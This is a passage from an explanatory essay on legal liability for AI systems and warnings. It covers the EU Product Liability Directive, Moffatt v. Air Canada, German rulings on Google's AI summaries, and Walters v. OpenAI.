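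Courts are more willing to accept a warning where no safer design exists. American manufacturers of many prescription drugs are usually not liable for unavoidable side effects if they properly warned doctors. This is probably the clearest case in which the law lets disclosure replace prevention, and it fits the conditions fairly well. A regulator has reviewed the drug, a doctor acts for the patient, and the patient can refuse. The drug may still cause irreversible harm, as the disease often does.

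In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems that run on a company's servers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In some situations the court will presume the defect, the causal link, or both.

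A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Its instructions and warnings affect what people are entitled to expect. If the provider of the skin-cancer checker clearly says that the checker misses one melanoma in ten, a single miss doesn't prove a defect. But according to the directive's recitals, a warning cannot by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. Manufacturers cannot exclude their liability by contract, so a line in the app's terms saying "use at your own risk" won't protect them. A court may, however, reduce the compensation if the user ignored clear advice to see a doctor.

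The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not damage to reputation or purely financial loss. It also doesn't treat information as a product. In an earlier case, an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the printed advice was not a defective product. The directive doesn't make clear whether a court would apply the same reasoning to bad medical advice from a chatbot or decide that the software that produced it was defective.

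### Chatbot providers in court

Disputes over false statements by chatbots have mostly involved money or reputation, so courts have decided them under other laws. An early example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

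Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said, and that the chatbot's answer included a link to the correct policy. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

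The Air Canada chatbot case left open whether disclaimers work, although people sometimes cite it as proof that they don't. Air Canada relied on its contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal never decided whether a contractual defence could have succeeded. The case also didn't involve a notice that the chatbot might be wrong.

A regional court in Munich addressed the question more directly in LG München I (2026). Google's "AI Overview", the summary it shows above its search results, said that a publishing house was known for dishonest practices such as luring people into subscriptions. The AI had mixed up the publisher with other companies. None of the linked websites made the connection. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew that they shouldn't blindly trust AI.

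The court replied that people are normally still liable for a statement even if further research could disprove it. The overview was self-contained and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so most users had no reason to check. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to verify every link. This is a good answer to many general disclaimers, because a company can't easily advertise quick answers and also expect users to repeat the research.

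The publisher also had nobody else to sue, because none of the websites had made the false claim. A rule that excused Google would therefore have left the publisher without protection. A warning might have made some readers more sceptical, but the publisher would still have suffered whenever a reader believed the summary.

The judgment has limits. It grants an interim injunction, a temporary order to stop (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*), and Google planned to appeal (Tech Times, 2026, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*). The overview carried no warning of unreliability, so the court did not have to decide what difference a prominent warning would have made. The publisher had also complained twice before going to court, so the court ruled on an error that Google had had a chance to correct.

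A second German case had the same feature. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how Google's AI Mode attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. The doctor complained the day he found out, and a lawyer's letter followed, but Google declined to act. In September 2026 a court in Aachen prohibited the statements, observing that Google could have discovered the mistake by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. *KI-Chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm has also held a business responsible for what its customer chatbot said.

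In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia dismissed a defamation claim over ChatGPT's false statement to a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. It did so partly because ChatGPT's warnings about mistakes meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. The journalist soon established that it was false and published nothing. The court also found that OpenAI had not been negligent and that Walters had suffered no actual damage.

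These results can be reconciled because the readers' circumstances differed. In Georgia, the only reader had seen the warnings, had time to check and did so before anyone was harmed. In Munich, anyone searching for the publisher could see the accusation with no warning beside it, and the publisher could not make them check.
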